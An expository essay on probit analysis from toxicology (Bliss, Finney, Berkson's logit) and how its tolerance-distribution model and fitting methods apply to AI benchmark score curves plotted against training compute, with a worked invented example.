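# Tolerance distributions and probit analysis as a precedent for AI benchmark curves

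## How a spread of thresholds produces an S-shaped curve

Toxicologists measure a poison's strength by its effect on living things. When the effect is all or nothing, such as whether an insect dies or a spore germinates, statisticians call it a quantal response. A single insect gives very little information, so the experimenter divides the insects into batches, gives each batch a different dose, and counts the dead. The share killed, plotted against dose, forms an S-shaped curve that rises slowly at low doses, steeply in the middle, and slowly again as it nears 100%.

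The usual explanation for the S-shaped curve is that individual insects differ in how much poison they can tolerate. Biologists built probit analysis on this idea in the 1930s, and it became the standard statistical method for analysing poison trials. Plotting AI systems' test scores against the computing power used to train them often produces a similar curve, which researchers can explain the same way by treating test questions like the insects. Some parts of the framework apply to test questions much better than others.

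### Thresholds and batches

In one series of trials, Strand exposed batches of about thirty flour beetles to carbon disulphide gas for five hours. The gas killed 7% of them at 49 milligrams per litre of air, 23% at 53, 52% at 61, 77% at 65, 94% at 69, and all of them at 77. Bliss used these figures in his 1935 paper *The Calculation of the Dosage-Mortality Curve* to teach biologists how to analyse such a curve, and he began by explaining what produces it.

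Suppose that for each beetle there is a smallest dose that will kill it. Bliss called this the individual lethal dose. The name that stuck is tolerance, which Finney (1952) preferred to the psychologists' word "threshold" in *Probit Analysis*, the textbook that brought the method to a wider public. The experimenter cannot observe a beetle's tolerance directly, only whether a given dose killed it. But a batch that gets dose x loses every beetle whose tolerance is x or less, so the percentage dead at x is the percentage of the population with tolerances up to x.

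For example, suppose ten insects have tolerances of 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 11, 13, 16, 21 and 31 milligrams, and five identical sets of these ten each receive a different dose.

| Dose (mg) | Log₁₀ of dose | Tolerances of the insects that die | Share killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.4 | none | 0% |
| 5 | 0.7 | 3, 5 | 20% |
| 10 | 1.0 | 3, 5, 6, 8, 9 | 50% |
| 20 | 1.3 | all but 21 and 31 | 80% |
| 40 | 1.6 | all ten | 100% |

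A cumulative distribution function gives, for every value x, the share of a population at or below x. The last column gives five points on such a function. The argument so far holds whether or not tolerances follow a bell curve. Tolerances spread evenly between two limits would give a straight line rising from one limit to the other, and two separate clusters of insects, one weak and one tough, would give a curve that rises in two steps. The curve is S-shaped when most tolerances lie near a middle value and few lie far from it, because a small increase in dose then exceeds the tolerances of many more insects in the middle but hardly any more at the ends.

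Bliss assumed that tolerances, like many biological measurements, follow the normal curve. With that assumption the share killed is

P(x) = F((x − μ)/σ),

where F is the cumulative form of the standard normal curve, μ is the centre of the tolerances and σ their standard deviation, both on whatever scale x uses. For the ten insects, with x as the logarithm of the dose, μ is about 1 and σ about 0.3. A dose of 20 milligrams has a logarithm of 1.3, one standard deviation above the centre, and F(1) is 0.84. The table has 8 dead out of 10, which is as near as ten insects can come.

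The formula also works in reverse, converting a death rate into a dose's position on the tolerance distribution. Bliss pointed out that if 38 of 40 beetles die, then 95% of tolerances lie below the dose, which on a normal curve puts the dose 1.645 standard deviations above the centre. If 20 of 40 die, the dose is exactly at the centre. If tolerances are normally distributed, the positions for different batches fall on a straight line when plotted against x. Bliss expressed these positions in a unit called the probit, which made it possible to fit the whole S-shaped curve with a ruler.

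Two numbers define any curve of this family. The first is the median effective dose, or ED50, at which half the population responds. Toxicologists call it the LD50 when the response is death. In 1927 the pharmacologist Trevan argued for using the median instead of the older "minimal lethal dose", and Finney's explanation of why is also relevant to AI tests. The smallest dose that kills any individual, or the largest that any individual survives, depends on the most extreme individual in the sample, and a bigger sample may well contain a more extreme one. The dose at the middle of the curve varies far less from sample to sample.

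The second number is the spread, σ, the standard deviation of log tolerance. Strand's beetles varied little in tolerance, so only 40% more gas raised the share killed from 7% to 94%. Bliss calculated that over most of the range, an increase of about 9% in concentration moved the kill by one standard deviation. Finney works through a trial of the insecticide rotenone on chrysanthemum aphids. Raising the affected share from 12% to 88% took nearly four times the dose, from 2.6 to 10.2 milligrams per litre. The same formula fits both trials, but the aphids varied more in tolerance than the beetles did.

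This explanation assumes that individuals have different thresholds. An S-shaped curve alone does not prove that they do, and a rival school explained the same curve by chance events acting on identical individuals.

### Why the dose axis is logarithmic

The tolerances of the ten insects are skewed on the ordinary scale. A dose of 10 milligrams kills half of them, but the toughest survives doses up to 31, and the average tolerance is higher than the median, at 12.3. Finney describes the same pattern in real insecticide trials, where a few insects with extremely high tolerances give the distribution a long tail. Taking logarithms shortens the tail. The doses in the table double at each step, so they are evenly spaced on the log scale, and on that scale the share killed is symmetrical about its middle.

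When Bliss plotted standard deviations against raw dose, the points nearly always bent instead of forming a straight line. Instead of giving up the normal curve, he asked whether raw dose was the right measure of susceptibility. Francis Galton had remarked in 1879 that living things often vary by ratios rather than by equal amounts. Plotting against the logarithm of the dose gave a straight line in the great majority of cases that toxicologists had tried.

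It was harder to explain why tolerances should be normally distributed on the logarithm of dose. One candidate was the Weber-Fechner law, which relates the strength of a sensation to the logarithm of the stimulus. Bliss objected that this would require the amount of poison that takes hold in the tissues to be directly proportional to the dose, and there was no evidence for that. He also expected tolerance to be symmetrical on some natural scale, because he saw an animal as an average over its essential cells, and averages tend towards the normal curve even when the individual values are badly skewed. He therefore reasoned that the logarithm must arise somewhere between the dose given and the amount the cells take up.

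He looked for it in adsorption, the process by which molecules stick to a surface. Langmuir's equation for adsorption is

y/(100 − y) = kxⁿ,

with x the concentration of the drug, y the percentage of the cell's capacity that the drug has filled, and k and n constants. Between about 20% and 80% of capacity, y is very nearly a straight line in log x. If tolerances are normal in the amount that the tissue takes up, they will therefore look normal in log dose as well, at least over that range.

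Lines on the log scale often stay straight past 90% killed, where Langmuir's curve should bend if a full kill meant full uptake. Bliss replied that live tissue can keep taking up poison well beyond the fatal amount, so every animal may be dead before uptake reaches 80%. At the low end, he had to assume that even the weakest insect survives until a fifth of its capacity is full. Both assumptions are possible, but he admitted that he had no uptake measurements to check them and settled for log dose as the working measure.

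Finney mentions the physical theories of adsorption but puts them outside the scope of his book. He holds that the log scale "requires no more justification than that it introduces a simplification into the analysis". The log scale also has the advantage that doubling the dose covers the same distance everywhere on the axis. For some fungicides, a fractional power of the dose seemed to work better than the logarithm, and Finney warned that there was no reason to expect a simple rescaling to always exist.

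Finney's justification for the log scale carries over to AI benchmarks because it requires only that the scale make the curve simple. Bliss's arguments from uptake and from averaging over cells are about animals, so anyone who wanted a mechanism behind a log scale for computing power would need a new argument.

### Items as organisms, compute as dose

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, on which researchers score AI systems. GPQA's items are graduate-level science questions, and IFEval's are requests with checkable instructions, such as a limit on the number of paragraphs. The score is usually the percentage of items the system gets right. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train the system.

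*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) fits S-curves to the scores of thousands of models on six benchmarks, plotted against the logarithm of compute. The curves follow the 98th percentile of scores at each level of compute, which is close to the best that models reach, rather than the average. At 10²⁴ FLOP they give 83% on IFEval, 54% on the hardest tier of a set of mathematics problems and 42% on GPQA. A simple S-curve did about as well as a much more flexible curve on the models it was fitted to, and slightly better on models released later. This roughly meets Finney's criterion for using a log scale.

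The threshold explanation carries over by a change of nouns.

| Insect trial | AI benchmark |
|---|---|
| Organism | Item |
| Dose | Training compute |
| Death | The model solves the item |
| Tolerance | Compute at which a model first solves the item |
| Percentage killed | Score |
| ED50 | Compute at which the score reaches 50% |
| Spread | Standard deviation of the items' log tolerances |

Easy benchmark items correspond to weak insects, because a model needs little training compute to solve them. If x is the logarithm of training compute in FLOP, a model solves every item whose tolerance is x or less. Its score is therefore the cumulative distribution of tolerances at x, and the formula P(x) = F((x − μ)/σ) applies. On this reading, the S-curve would be steep if the items were all about equally hard, just as Strand's beetles had similar tolerances, and shallow if the benchmark mixed easy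 questions with very hard ones.

Benchmark researchers already interpret the slope as a measure of how widely a benchmark's tasks differ in difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) fits S-curves to the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, with a common scale of estimated capability and a separate slope for each benchmark. The research organisation Epoch AI keeps an index of model capability based on the same principle. On one benchmark, a model needs about 35 more index points to get from an expected 20% to an expected 80%, while on another it needs about 13. The horizontal axis in both the paper and the index is capability, which the researchers infer from the scores themselves. The fits don't use compute, so putting compute on that axis is a further step.

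The comparison between insects and benchmark items is imperfect because a model can attempt the same item many times, whereas an insect dies only once. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, let each of 12 models try each question up to 32 times. METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, runs each model about eight times per task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. If a model solves an item on 11 of 32 attempts, the result doesn't fit a dead-or-alive classification. Finney allowed that an individual's tolerance probably shifts from one occasion to the next, but a trial that kills its subjects can't reveal those shifts. Repeated attempts at an item do reveal them, so "first solved" has to be defined by a rule.

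How closely models agree on which tasks are harder depends on the criterion for counting a task as learned. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) tracks the order in which nine models learn a set of tasks during training. When a task counts as learned at 50% accuracy, the average rank correlation between pairs of models is 0.86, where 1 would mean an identical order, and the lowest is 0.60. When the criterion is half of maximum performance, the average falls to 0.53 and the lowest to 0.09. The first result suggests that tasks that are hard for one model are mostly hard for the others, which supports treating tolerance as a property of the task itself. The second is a reason to check which criterion was used to define any claimed tolerance.

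Finney describes a few assays that measure tolerance directly. In the "cat method", an anaesthetised cat receives a slow infusion of digitalis until it dies. Another design gives one animal a rising series of doses, with time to recover after each. Finney thought the second design of little use in most cases, because it requires that earlier doses leave no trace. An attempt does not change a benchmark item, so researchers can give the same item to successive models and see where the answers become correct. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses a design of this sort, collecting repeated answers to each item from an ordered series of models. Finney's condition fails if the item and its answer leak into the training data of the next model.

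Training compute is also an imperfect match for dose. In an insect trial the experimenter sets the concentration, draws the batches at random from one stock and tries to keep everything else the same, so that any difference in kill comes from the poison. AI developers choose compute together with the training data, the model design and the later fine-tuning, all of which have changed over the same years in which compute has grown. Zhang and colleagues call their data observational and do not claim that compute is the only driver. In their collection, models with similar compute often score very differently, and among models without fine-tuning a larger one quite often scores below a smaller one. On the mathematics benchmark the whole curve kept moving up from one period to the next at the same compute, which in an insect trial would be a reason to check whether the poison had changed.

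### Who has drawn the comparison

As of late 2026, no published work on AI benchmarks appears to name bioassay as its model and treat training compute as the dose. Two related papers apply dose-response ideas to language models, but neither has a curve of benchmark score against compute. In *Instruction Capacity* (2026), the dose is the number of instructions a model must carry out at once, and success falls as the dose rises. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) defines a "behavioral ED50". The experiment repeatedly feeds a model's output back to it, inserts disruptive text, and looks for the number of tokens (word fragments) at which half the runs end up somewhere different from an undisturbed run. It includes untreated controls because some runs drift apart without any disturbance, much as some insects die without any poison.

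An older precedent from computing, *Observed Universality of Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Geometry* (2009), explicitly borrows the LD50 and probit fits to describe how an algorithm goes from nearly always succeeding to nearly always failing on randomly generated problems. The probit fitted best of the three curves tested, but it missed by a large margin at the most extreme point. A computer can generate such random problems without limit, so they are far more like a stock of laboratory insects than like a few hundred questions that experts wrote by hand.

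Most people who work on benchmarks have reached the threshold picture through mental testing. Their standard tool is item response theory, which psychologists developed for examinations. It places each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty on one scale, and makes the chance of a right answer depend on the gap between them. Ho and colleagues describe their method as similar in spirit to it, and compare their difficulty ratings to the ratings that chess sites give to puzzles. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, use it to find which biology tasks still distinguish one generation of models from the next. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook *AI Measurement Science* presents psychometrics as an example for the whole field of AI evaluation. The LessWrong essay *a benchmark is a sensor* independently showed that questions of equal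 difficulty make a test sensitive over a narrow range, and questions of mixed difficulty over a wide one. Readers replied by pointing to item response theory, and nobody in the exchange seems to have thought of the experiments on beetles.

Sun and colleagues come closest to Bliss's model, though they don't mention him. They treat a benchmark as a distribution of difficulties and write the score as an average over items, (1/n) Σ s(zᵢ), where zᵢ is the difficulty of item i and s(z) is the model's chance of solving an item that hard. If s is a sharp step, so that the model always solves items below some difficulty and never those above it, the average is the share of items below that difficulty, which is Bliss's cumulative curve. The threshold model is a special case of theirs. They estimated difficulties for 25 benchmarks and drew the cumulative curve of each. In 10 of the 25, the difficulties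 differed from an even spread by at least a tenth of the full range on average, and many of the curves had wide gaps with no items in them. The difference from an even spread doesn't by itself count against the analogy, since a normal distribution would differ from it too. The gaps are a bigger problem, because Bliss had some reason to expect a smooth hump, since his subjects came from a breeding population, whereas the difficulty of a benchmark's items depends on what its designers decided to include.

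The two traditions have always been closely related. Finney opens his chapter on tolerance with examples of a stimulus, including a vitamin, a drug and a mental test. In the last example, the person taking the test is the subject, like the insect, and the test corresponds to the poison. Item response theory keeps this arrangement. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter on the structure of evaluation results, also uses "subject" and "item" as its basic terms. The analogy for benchmark curves reverses the roles, so that the items correspond to the insects and the model supplies the dose.

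## What probit analysis estimates and how the line is fitted

Probit analysis uses the results from a few batches to estimate μ and σ, the mean and standard deviation of the log tolerances. It also gives a standard error for each estimate and tests whether a normal curve fits the data. The method needs only the doses, the batch sizes and the number of responses in each batch, so the same calculation can be applied to benchmark scores, though some of its assumptions fit benchmarks badly.

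### From percentages to a line

The first step turns each percentage into a probit: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. (Bliss's tables add 5 to each; the figures here leave it out.) If log tolerances are normal, the probit Y at log dose x lies on the line

Y = (x − μ)/σ,

which crosses zero at μ and has a slope of 1/σ.

Psychologists had this idea long before toxicologists did. Finney credits Fechner, who in 1860 applied the same transformation to people's judgements of which of two weights was heavier. Biologists rediscovered it several times before Gaddum and Bliss made it standard.

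Fitting the line by hand is a loop:

1. Convert each proportion to a probit and plot it against log dose.
2. Draw a provisional straight line through the points by eye.
3. Read off the probit that the line predicts at each dose, and use it to work out how much weight that point deserves.
4. Calculate the best-fitting line with those weights.
5. Put the new line in place of the provisional one and go back to step 3, until the line stops moving.

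The iterative fitting usually converges quickly. For the rotenone trial on aphids, with about fifty insects at each of five doses, the line Finney drew by eye gave an LD50 of 4.86 milligrams per litre and a slope of 4.01. One round of calculation gave 4.85 and 4.18, and a second moved the slope only to 4.20, a small fraction of its standard error of 0.47. He thought that many experimenters wasted time on the arithmetic when a line drawn by eye would have been good enough.

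The loop converges on the maximum likelihood estimate, the values of μ and σ that make the observed counts most probable. Statistical software now does this in one command, usually under the name probit regression. In theory, no other method is more precise if the sample is large enough and the assumed curve is right, but Finney admitted that nobody knew how large was enough. A benchmark with several hundred items is at least more likely to be large enough than batches of fifty aphids.

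### Why points near 50% count most

A test on 100 insects gives a more precise probit when the true percentage killed is 50% than when it is 95%, even though the standard error of the percentage is larger (5 points rather than 2.2). The S-curve is nearly four times as steep in the middle as it is at 95%, so an error of 5 points in the middle shifts the probit by about 0.13, while an error of 2.2 points at 95% shifts it by 0.21.

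In symbols, the standard error of a proportion is √(pq/n), where p is the proportion responding, q is 1 − p and n is the batch size. Dividing by z, the height of the normal curve at that point, converts it into an error in the probit. The weight is one over the square of that error:

weight = n z²/(pq).

Each insect contributes 0.64 to the weight at a 50% kill, 0.44 at 16% or 84%, and 0.13 at about 2% or 98%. Bliss calculated that matching the accuracy of a 50% kill therefore takes three times as many animals at 95%, and nearly ten times as many at 99%.

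The p in the formula is the proportion that the provisional line predicts. Gaddum had used the observed proportion, and Bliss showed that this biases the fit. A batch whose observed proportion happens to be closer to 50% than it should be gets too much weight. This happens above 50% when too few insects die and below 50% when too many die, and both errors flatten the line. On a benchmark, a line that is too flat would make the items look more varied in difficulty than they are.

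### Scores of 0% and 100%

A batch with no survivors has an infinite probit, so it cannot be plotted. The statistician R. A. Fisher explained in an appendix to Bliss's paper that dropping such batches biases the line. A high dose would then enter the calculation only when some insect happened to survive it, and the line would predict too many survivors.

Fisher solved this by giving the batch a finite stand-in value, Y + q/z, where Y is the probit that the provisional line predicts at that dose and q is the predicted share of survivors. This value always lies above the line because fewer insects survived than predicted. If no insects died, the stand-in value is Y − p/z, where p is the predicted share killed. Finney's version of the loop applies the same correction at every dose, with the formula Y + (p_obs − p)/z, where p_obs is the observed share killed.

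At the highest gas concentration in Strand's trials, all 29 beetles in one batch died. Bliss's provisional line predicted a probit of 2.61, and the correction raised it to 2.95. The whole batch had a weight of 1.2 in the fit, about what two beetles would contribute at the midpoint. The result therefore stays in the fit but can shift the line only slightly.

### An invented benchmark

Suppose a benchmark has 400 items and four models, trained with 10²³, 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, score as follows. All the numbers are made up.

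| Training compute (FLOP) | Score | Probit | Weight per item | Weight of 400 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 6.7% | −1.5 | 0.27 | 108 |
| 10²⁴ | 30.9% | −0.5 | 0.58 | 232 |
| 10²⁵ | 69.1% | 0.5 | 0.58 | 232 |
| 10²⁶ | 93.3% | 1.5 | 0.27 | 108 |

The probits rise by exactly 1 for every factor of ten in compute, so the slope is 1 and the spread σ is one factor of ten. The line crosses zero halfway between the second and third models, at 10^24.5 FLOP. The points already lie on a line, so the loop does not change the fit.

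When the midpoint is near the average of the doses tested, its standard error is roughly one over the slope times the square root of the total weight. Here the total weight is 680, so the standard error is 1/√680, or 0.038 on the log scale, and the 95% range for the midpoint is about 2.7 × 10²⁴ to 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This range would be correct if each model had faced its own independent set of 400 items, but real benchmarks give every model the same items, which changes the error.

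The standard error of the slope is 0.041, so the spread is also known to within about 4%. Points further up the curve are less certain, because an error in the slope has more effect further from the middle of the data. The estimated compute needed for a 90% score is about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a standard error of 0.065, compared with 0.038 for the midpoint. Finney regretted the same problem in toxicology, where people usually care most about doses that kill nearly everything.

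If a fifth model, trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, solved all 400 items, Fisher's correction would keep it in the fit. The line predicts a probit of 2.5 for it, which means two or three failures in 400 items. The corrected probit is 2.85, and its weight is 20, compared with a total of 680 for the other four models.

Finney repeats a warning by another statistician, Wadley, that transformations tempt people to treat the transformed number as the thing they are studying. Here, the probits are only a means of estimating a midpoint in FLOP and a spread in factors of ten, which are the results to report.

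### Testing the fit

The software will return a midpoint and a spread for any set of scores, including scores that look nothing like an S-curve. The usual check on the fit is a chi-square test. For each dose, the difference between the observed number of responses and the number the line predicts is squared and divided by np(1 − p), the variance expected from chance alone. The results are then added up. If the line is right and the deviations are due to chance, the total should be near the number of doses minus two, because the fit estimates two parameters. For the aphids the total was 1.6, against an expected 3, and only a value above 7.8 would have been suspicious at the usual 5% level.

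A large chi-square total has two possible causes, and a plot of the points usually shows which. If the points bend away from the line, the curve or the dose scale is wrong. If they scatter on both sides, the batches differ by more than chance would explain, perhaps because insects in one batch share a history that made them tougher. Finney's example of such scatter is a trial of ethylene oxide on grain beetles, in which one batch lost 57% of its insects and another, at a higher dose, lost 26%. The chi-square was 19.7 where 5 was expected.

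For scatter of this kind he keeps the fitted line and increases the standard errors. Dividing the chi-square of 19.7 by its expected value of 5, the number of degrees of freedom, gives a heterogeneity factor of 3.95. He multiplies every variance by this factor, so the standard errors roughly double. The factor is a rough estimate from very few numbers, so the 95% range also needs a larger multiplier than the usual 1.96. The multiplier is 2.57 with five degrees of freedom and 12.7 with one.

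With only four models, one that lies far from the fitted line can make the estimate of the midpoint nearly useless. Suppose the invented 10²⁵ model had scored 80% instead of 69.1%. The chi-square would be about 13.8, where 2 is expected, giving a heterogeneity factor of 6.9. The standard error of the midpoint would rise from 0.037 to 0.097, and the multiplier for two degrees of freedom is 4.3. The 95% range would then extend at least a factor of 2.6 either side of the midpoint, instead of a factor of 1.2.

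Finney's remedy is to run several batches at the same dose. In a trial of ammonia on flour beetles, with two batches at each of eight concentrations, he compared the scatter between batches at one dose with the scatter of the doses around the line. The two were similar enough to pool, which gave a factor of 2.3 based on 14 degrees of freedom, compared with 3.1 based on 6 from the dose totals alone. The equivalent for AI is several models trained with about the same compute. On a 400-item benchmark, chance alone gives a standard deviation of at most 2.5 percentage points in a model's score. Zhang and colleagues found that models with similar compute often score very differently, so a fit to individual models will usually need a large factor. The factor widens the error bars to allow for random scatter, but it doesn't correct the bias in the slope that arises if larger models also tend to have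 better training data.

A small chi-square is weak evidence that the curve is right. Armitage and Allen, in *Methods of Estimating the LD50 in Quantal Response Data*, refitted twelve published data sets, most with fewer than ten doses. The chi-squares from the probit fits totalled 51, against an expected 62. They took this as a hint that the test often understates real departures from the model.

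The test result also depends on which data points the analyst includes. In three of those twelve data sets, earlier authors had left out the lowest doses. One had dropped four doses of a fly spray to get a satisfactory probit line. Another was Bliss, whose two weakest gas concentrations killed more beetles than his main line predicted. He fitted them with a separate line with less than half the slope, called such bends common, and did not try to explain them. Guessing on multiple-choice items would raise the low end of a benchmark curve in much the same way.

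### Kärber's method, and where to put the doses

Anyone who doubts the normal curve can estimate the midpoint without it. Kärber published the best-known method in 1931, and Spearman had proposed it in 1908. If 31% of items fall to one model and 69% to the next one up, then 38% of the tolerances lie between those two doses. Kärber's method places them all at the middle of the interval on the log scale, does the same for every other interval, and takes the average:

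M = Σ (pᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ)(xᵢ + xᵢ₊₁)/2.

The doses have to produce responses covering the whole range from 0% to 100%. If they don't, analysts usually assume that the next dose down would give 0% and the next one up 100%. With assumed scores of 0% at 10²² FLOP and 100% at 10²⁷ FLOP, the method again gives 10^24.5 for the invented benchmark. The standard error is 0.037, slightly smaller than the probit fit's only because the method treats the two assumed scores as certain.

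An experimenter who already knows roughly where the midpoint lies can put the doses close to it, and probit analysis can use those data while Kärber's method can't. Finney quotes figures from Gaddum for doses spaced evenly over the whole range. The variance of the estimated midpoint is then on average 0.564σd/n for Kärber's method and 0.554σd/n for probit analysis, a 2% advantage for probit analysis, where d is the gap between log doses. Finney calls this comparison "entirely misleading" because it holds only for experiments laid out to suit Kärber's method.

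The invented benchmark used 1,600 item attempts, 400 for each of four models. If all 1,600 had gone to the two middle models, with new items for each attempt, the total weight would have risen from 680 to 930 and the variance of the midpoint would have fallen by 27%. But the standard error of the slope would have risen from 0.041 to 0.066, and the fit could not have been tested, because a line can always be drawn exactly through two points.

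Kärber's method can also be inaccurate when most of the doses lie on one side of the LD50. Armitage and Allen applied it to a trial on 5,495 male flies in which most doses were above the LD50. The probit estimate was 66.5 milligrams per 100 cc, with a 95% range of 64.0 to 69.1. Kärber's method gave 70.1, which was pulled towards the middle of the doses, but it gave 65.9 after they dropped the extreme doses. It did well in very small trials with five mice at each dose, and they recommended it or a similar shortcut for batches of fewer than about eight animals.

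Few benchmarks are that small, but the gaps that Sun and colleagues found in item difficulties are another reason to use a method that doesn't assume a normal curve. Kärber's method estimates the average log tolerance, which equals the median only if the distribution is symmetrical. Running both methods takes little computation. If their estimates differed by much more than their errors, that would suggest that the item difficulties are skewed or that the models don't cover the range of difficulties.

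Finney's rules for choosing doses apply directly to benchmarks. To estimate the midpoint, he recommends doses expected to give responses between about 16% and 84%, and advises against doses likely to give less than 2% or more than 98%. Estimating the spread as well requires a somewhat wider range. If little is known in advance, the first priority is to have doses on both sides of 50%. Benchmark analysts can rarely get a model of a chosen size, but they can choose which existing models to test. At a score of 98%, 400 items give as much information about the midpoint as 75 items would at 50%. Once the newest models have nearly saturated a benchmark, testing some older and smaller ones will improve the estimate of the midpoint more than adding the next release.

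## Probit or logit: what the choice of curve can and cannot show

The fitting method described so far assumes that log tolerances follow a normal curve. Berkson (1944), in *Application of the logistic function to bio-assay*, proposed the logistic curve instead. He defended it against the probit school for more than thirty years, and it is now the usual choice for AI benchmark scores. The dispute is still useful because it showed that two S-curves can be hard to tell apart and can differ widely outside the range of the data.

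### Berkson's case for the logistic

The logistic curve is

P(x) = 1/(1 + e^−(α + βx)),

where x is the log dose, α sets the curve's position and β its steepness. The odds of responding are P/(1 − P), so a 50% chance has odds of 1 and a 99% chance has odds of 99. On a logistic curve, the natural logarithm of the odds is the straight line α + βx. Berkson called this logarithm the logit, by analogy with Bliss's probit, and met a good deal of derision for it, according to Cramer (2003), in *The origins and development of the logit model*. The fitting loop works as before, with logits in place of probits.

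Berkson favored the logistic partly because he thought the tolerance distribution was probably a fiction. The logistic did not seem to depend on one, because it already followed from several laws in biology and chemistry. Verhulst had derived it in 1838 for populations whose growth is proportional to both their current size and the room they have left. Chemists used the same equation for reactions whose product speeds up its own production, and Berkson had co-written a paper on those reactions in 1929.

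A third law is the adsorption equation from Bliss's discussion of log dose, y/(100 − y) = kxⁿ, where y is the percentage of a cell's capacity that a drug has filled. Taking logarithms of both sides shows that the logit of y is linear in log x. If the percentage of insects killed equalled the percentage of capacity filled, the dose-response curve would be exactly logistic. The pharmacologist A. J. Clark treated the two percentages as equal in one analysis, but Bliss objected that they differ because uptake can continue past the fatal amount.

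Verhulst's equation and the chemists' version of it also describe growth over time, whereas a dose-response curve compares different doses at one time. In a 1951 article, *Why I Prefer Logits to Probits*, Berkson tried to adapt the chemical argument to dose-response curves. According to Cramer, this convinced few people because the argument is still about a process in time.

Berkson's practical argument was stronger. People did these calculations by hand, and probits required printed tables of the normal curve and its height, while logits required only logarithms. Logits also simplified the weight of one insect in the fit from z²/(pq) to pq. *Approximation of Chi-Square by Probits and by Logits* (Berkson, 1946) showed on hypothetical examples that a shortcut for chi-square was more accurate with logits. The probit version could be too high or too low, while the logit version was always too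 low. His 1944 paper also compared the two curves on seven sets of published data, and the logistic had a somewhat better chi-square.

### Finney's reply

Finney answered in the 1952 edition of his textbook. (Cramer writes that Finney ignored the logit in that edition, but its short section on alternatives to the normal curve covers Berkson's work.) Finney conceded that the normal curve might be inexact, but saw no reason to think that the tolerance distribution implied by the logistic was closer to the truth. He thought that "only very numerous data could discriminate" between the normal curve, the logistic and a third curve based on the sine function. In practice, conclusions from all three would often agree well enough for the choice not to matter. He also suggested that the logistic might suit one of his own examples better, a trial of how strongly lime sulphur repels honeybees.

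Finney's phrase "the tolerance distributions to which they correspond" contains an answer to Berkson. Choosing the logit does not remove tolerances from the theory, because any curve that rises steadily from 0% to 100% is the cumulative distribution of something. The logistic curve corresponds to a bell-shaped tolerance distribution with heavier tails than the normal, and Armitage and Allen present the logit as the assumption that log tolerances follow this distribution. Defenders of the probit were therefore also wrong to complain that the logit had no proper tolerance distribution behind it. When the economists Aitchison and Brown dismissed the logit in 1957 for lacking a "well-recognized and manageable" tolerance distribution, they were objecting more to its unfamiliarity than to its truth.

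The quarrel lasted longer than it should have, partly because Berkson was also attacking maximum likelihood, which brought him into conflict with Fisher. By the third edition of his textbook, Finney had come to think that what matters is how the response depends on dose, and that the tolerance distribution is "merely a substructure". By then statisticians were using the logit widely for problems unrelated to poisons. Cramer counted the articles in the main English-language statistical journals that contained each word. In 1950–54, 50 contained "probit" and 15 contained "logit". The logit was ahead by 1970–74, and in 1990–94 the counts were 127 for "probit" and 311 for "logit". He attributes the change to the logit's usefulness for other problems, and doesn't think anyone had shown that it described insects' tolerances more accurately.

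### How close the two curves are

In 1935, nine years before Berkson's paper, Bliss compared his normal curve with the curve from the adsorption equation and called them "experimentally inseparable between kills of 15 and 85 per cent".

The invented benchmark from the previous section shows why. Its midpoint was 10^24.5 FLOP, and its log tolerances had a spread of one factor of ten. Suppose a logistic curve has the same midpoint and also meets the normal curve one spread above the midpoint, where both reach 84%. Then β is 1.67 per factor of ten.

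| Share of items solved | Compute on the normal curve (FLOP) | Compute on the logistic curve (FLOP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.2 × 10²⁴ | 3.2 × 10²⁴ | 1 |
| 75% | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 0.96 |
| 84% | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | 1 |
| 90% | 6.0 × 10²⁵ | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.09 |
| 99% | 6.7 × 10²⁶ | 1.8 × 10²⁷ | 2.7 |
| 99.9% | 3.9 × 10²⁷ | 4.4 × 10²⁸ | 11 |

Between 16% and 84%, the probit and logistic curves differ by at most 0.6 percentage points. The logistic reaches 90% at 9% more compute than the probit, and 99.9% at 11 times as much. The lower end mirrors the upper, so the logistic reaches 0.1% at an eleventh of the probit's compute.

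Dividing the logit by the probit at each level shows where the curves separate. If the ratio were constant, a straight line in logits would also be straight in probits, and the curves would be identical. *The Normal Cumulative Distribution Function and the Logistic Ogive* (Linacre, 1997) gives the ratio as about 1.6 near the centre, 1.65 at 80%, 1.70 at 88%, 1.80 at 96%, 1.98 at 99% and 2.24 at 99.9%. So the ratio changes slowly where most data lie and quickly where there are usually few data. Psychometricians convert between the two scales with a constant of 1.7, which minimises the largest gap between the curves.

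The curves are hard to distinguish despite the large ratios in the table, because an experimenter sees percentages. The two matched curves differ by at most 1.2 percentage points, near 97%. A score of 97% on 400 items has a standard deviation of about 0.9 points from chance alone.

### How many observations it takes

Chambers and Cox (1967) worked out how large an experiment has to be to distinguish the normal curve from the logistic. For trials with three dose levels, they calculated the power of a test, meaning its probability of rejecting the logistic curve when the normal curve is true, and the reverse. They looked for the dose spacing that would discriminate best and found that about 1,000 observations were necessary "for even modest sensitivity".

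Whether an experiment can distinguish the two curves depends heavily on how the doses are spaced. Suppose there are three doses, one at the midpoint and two equally far above and below it, with true responses of 20%, 50% and 80%. Both curves can pass through all three points exactly, so no number of insects would separate them. To distinguish the curves, the doses have to be placed asymmetrically around the midpoint or reach into the tails, where each observation carries little weight. The designs that Finney recommended for estimating the midpoint, with responses between about 16% and 84%, are therefore close to the worst for choosing a curve.

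The invented benchmark has this weakness too. If its log tolerances are normal and an analyst fits a logistic curve to the four scores, the best fit is within about 1.1 percentage points of every score. With 400 items per model, that misfit raises the expected chi-square statistic from 2, its value if the logistic were correct, to about 2.6. To have an 80% chance of rejecting the logistic at the 5% level, the analyst would need each model to attempt roughly 6,000 items.

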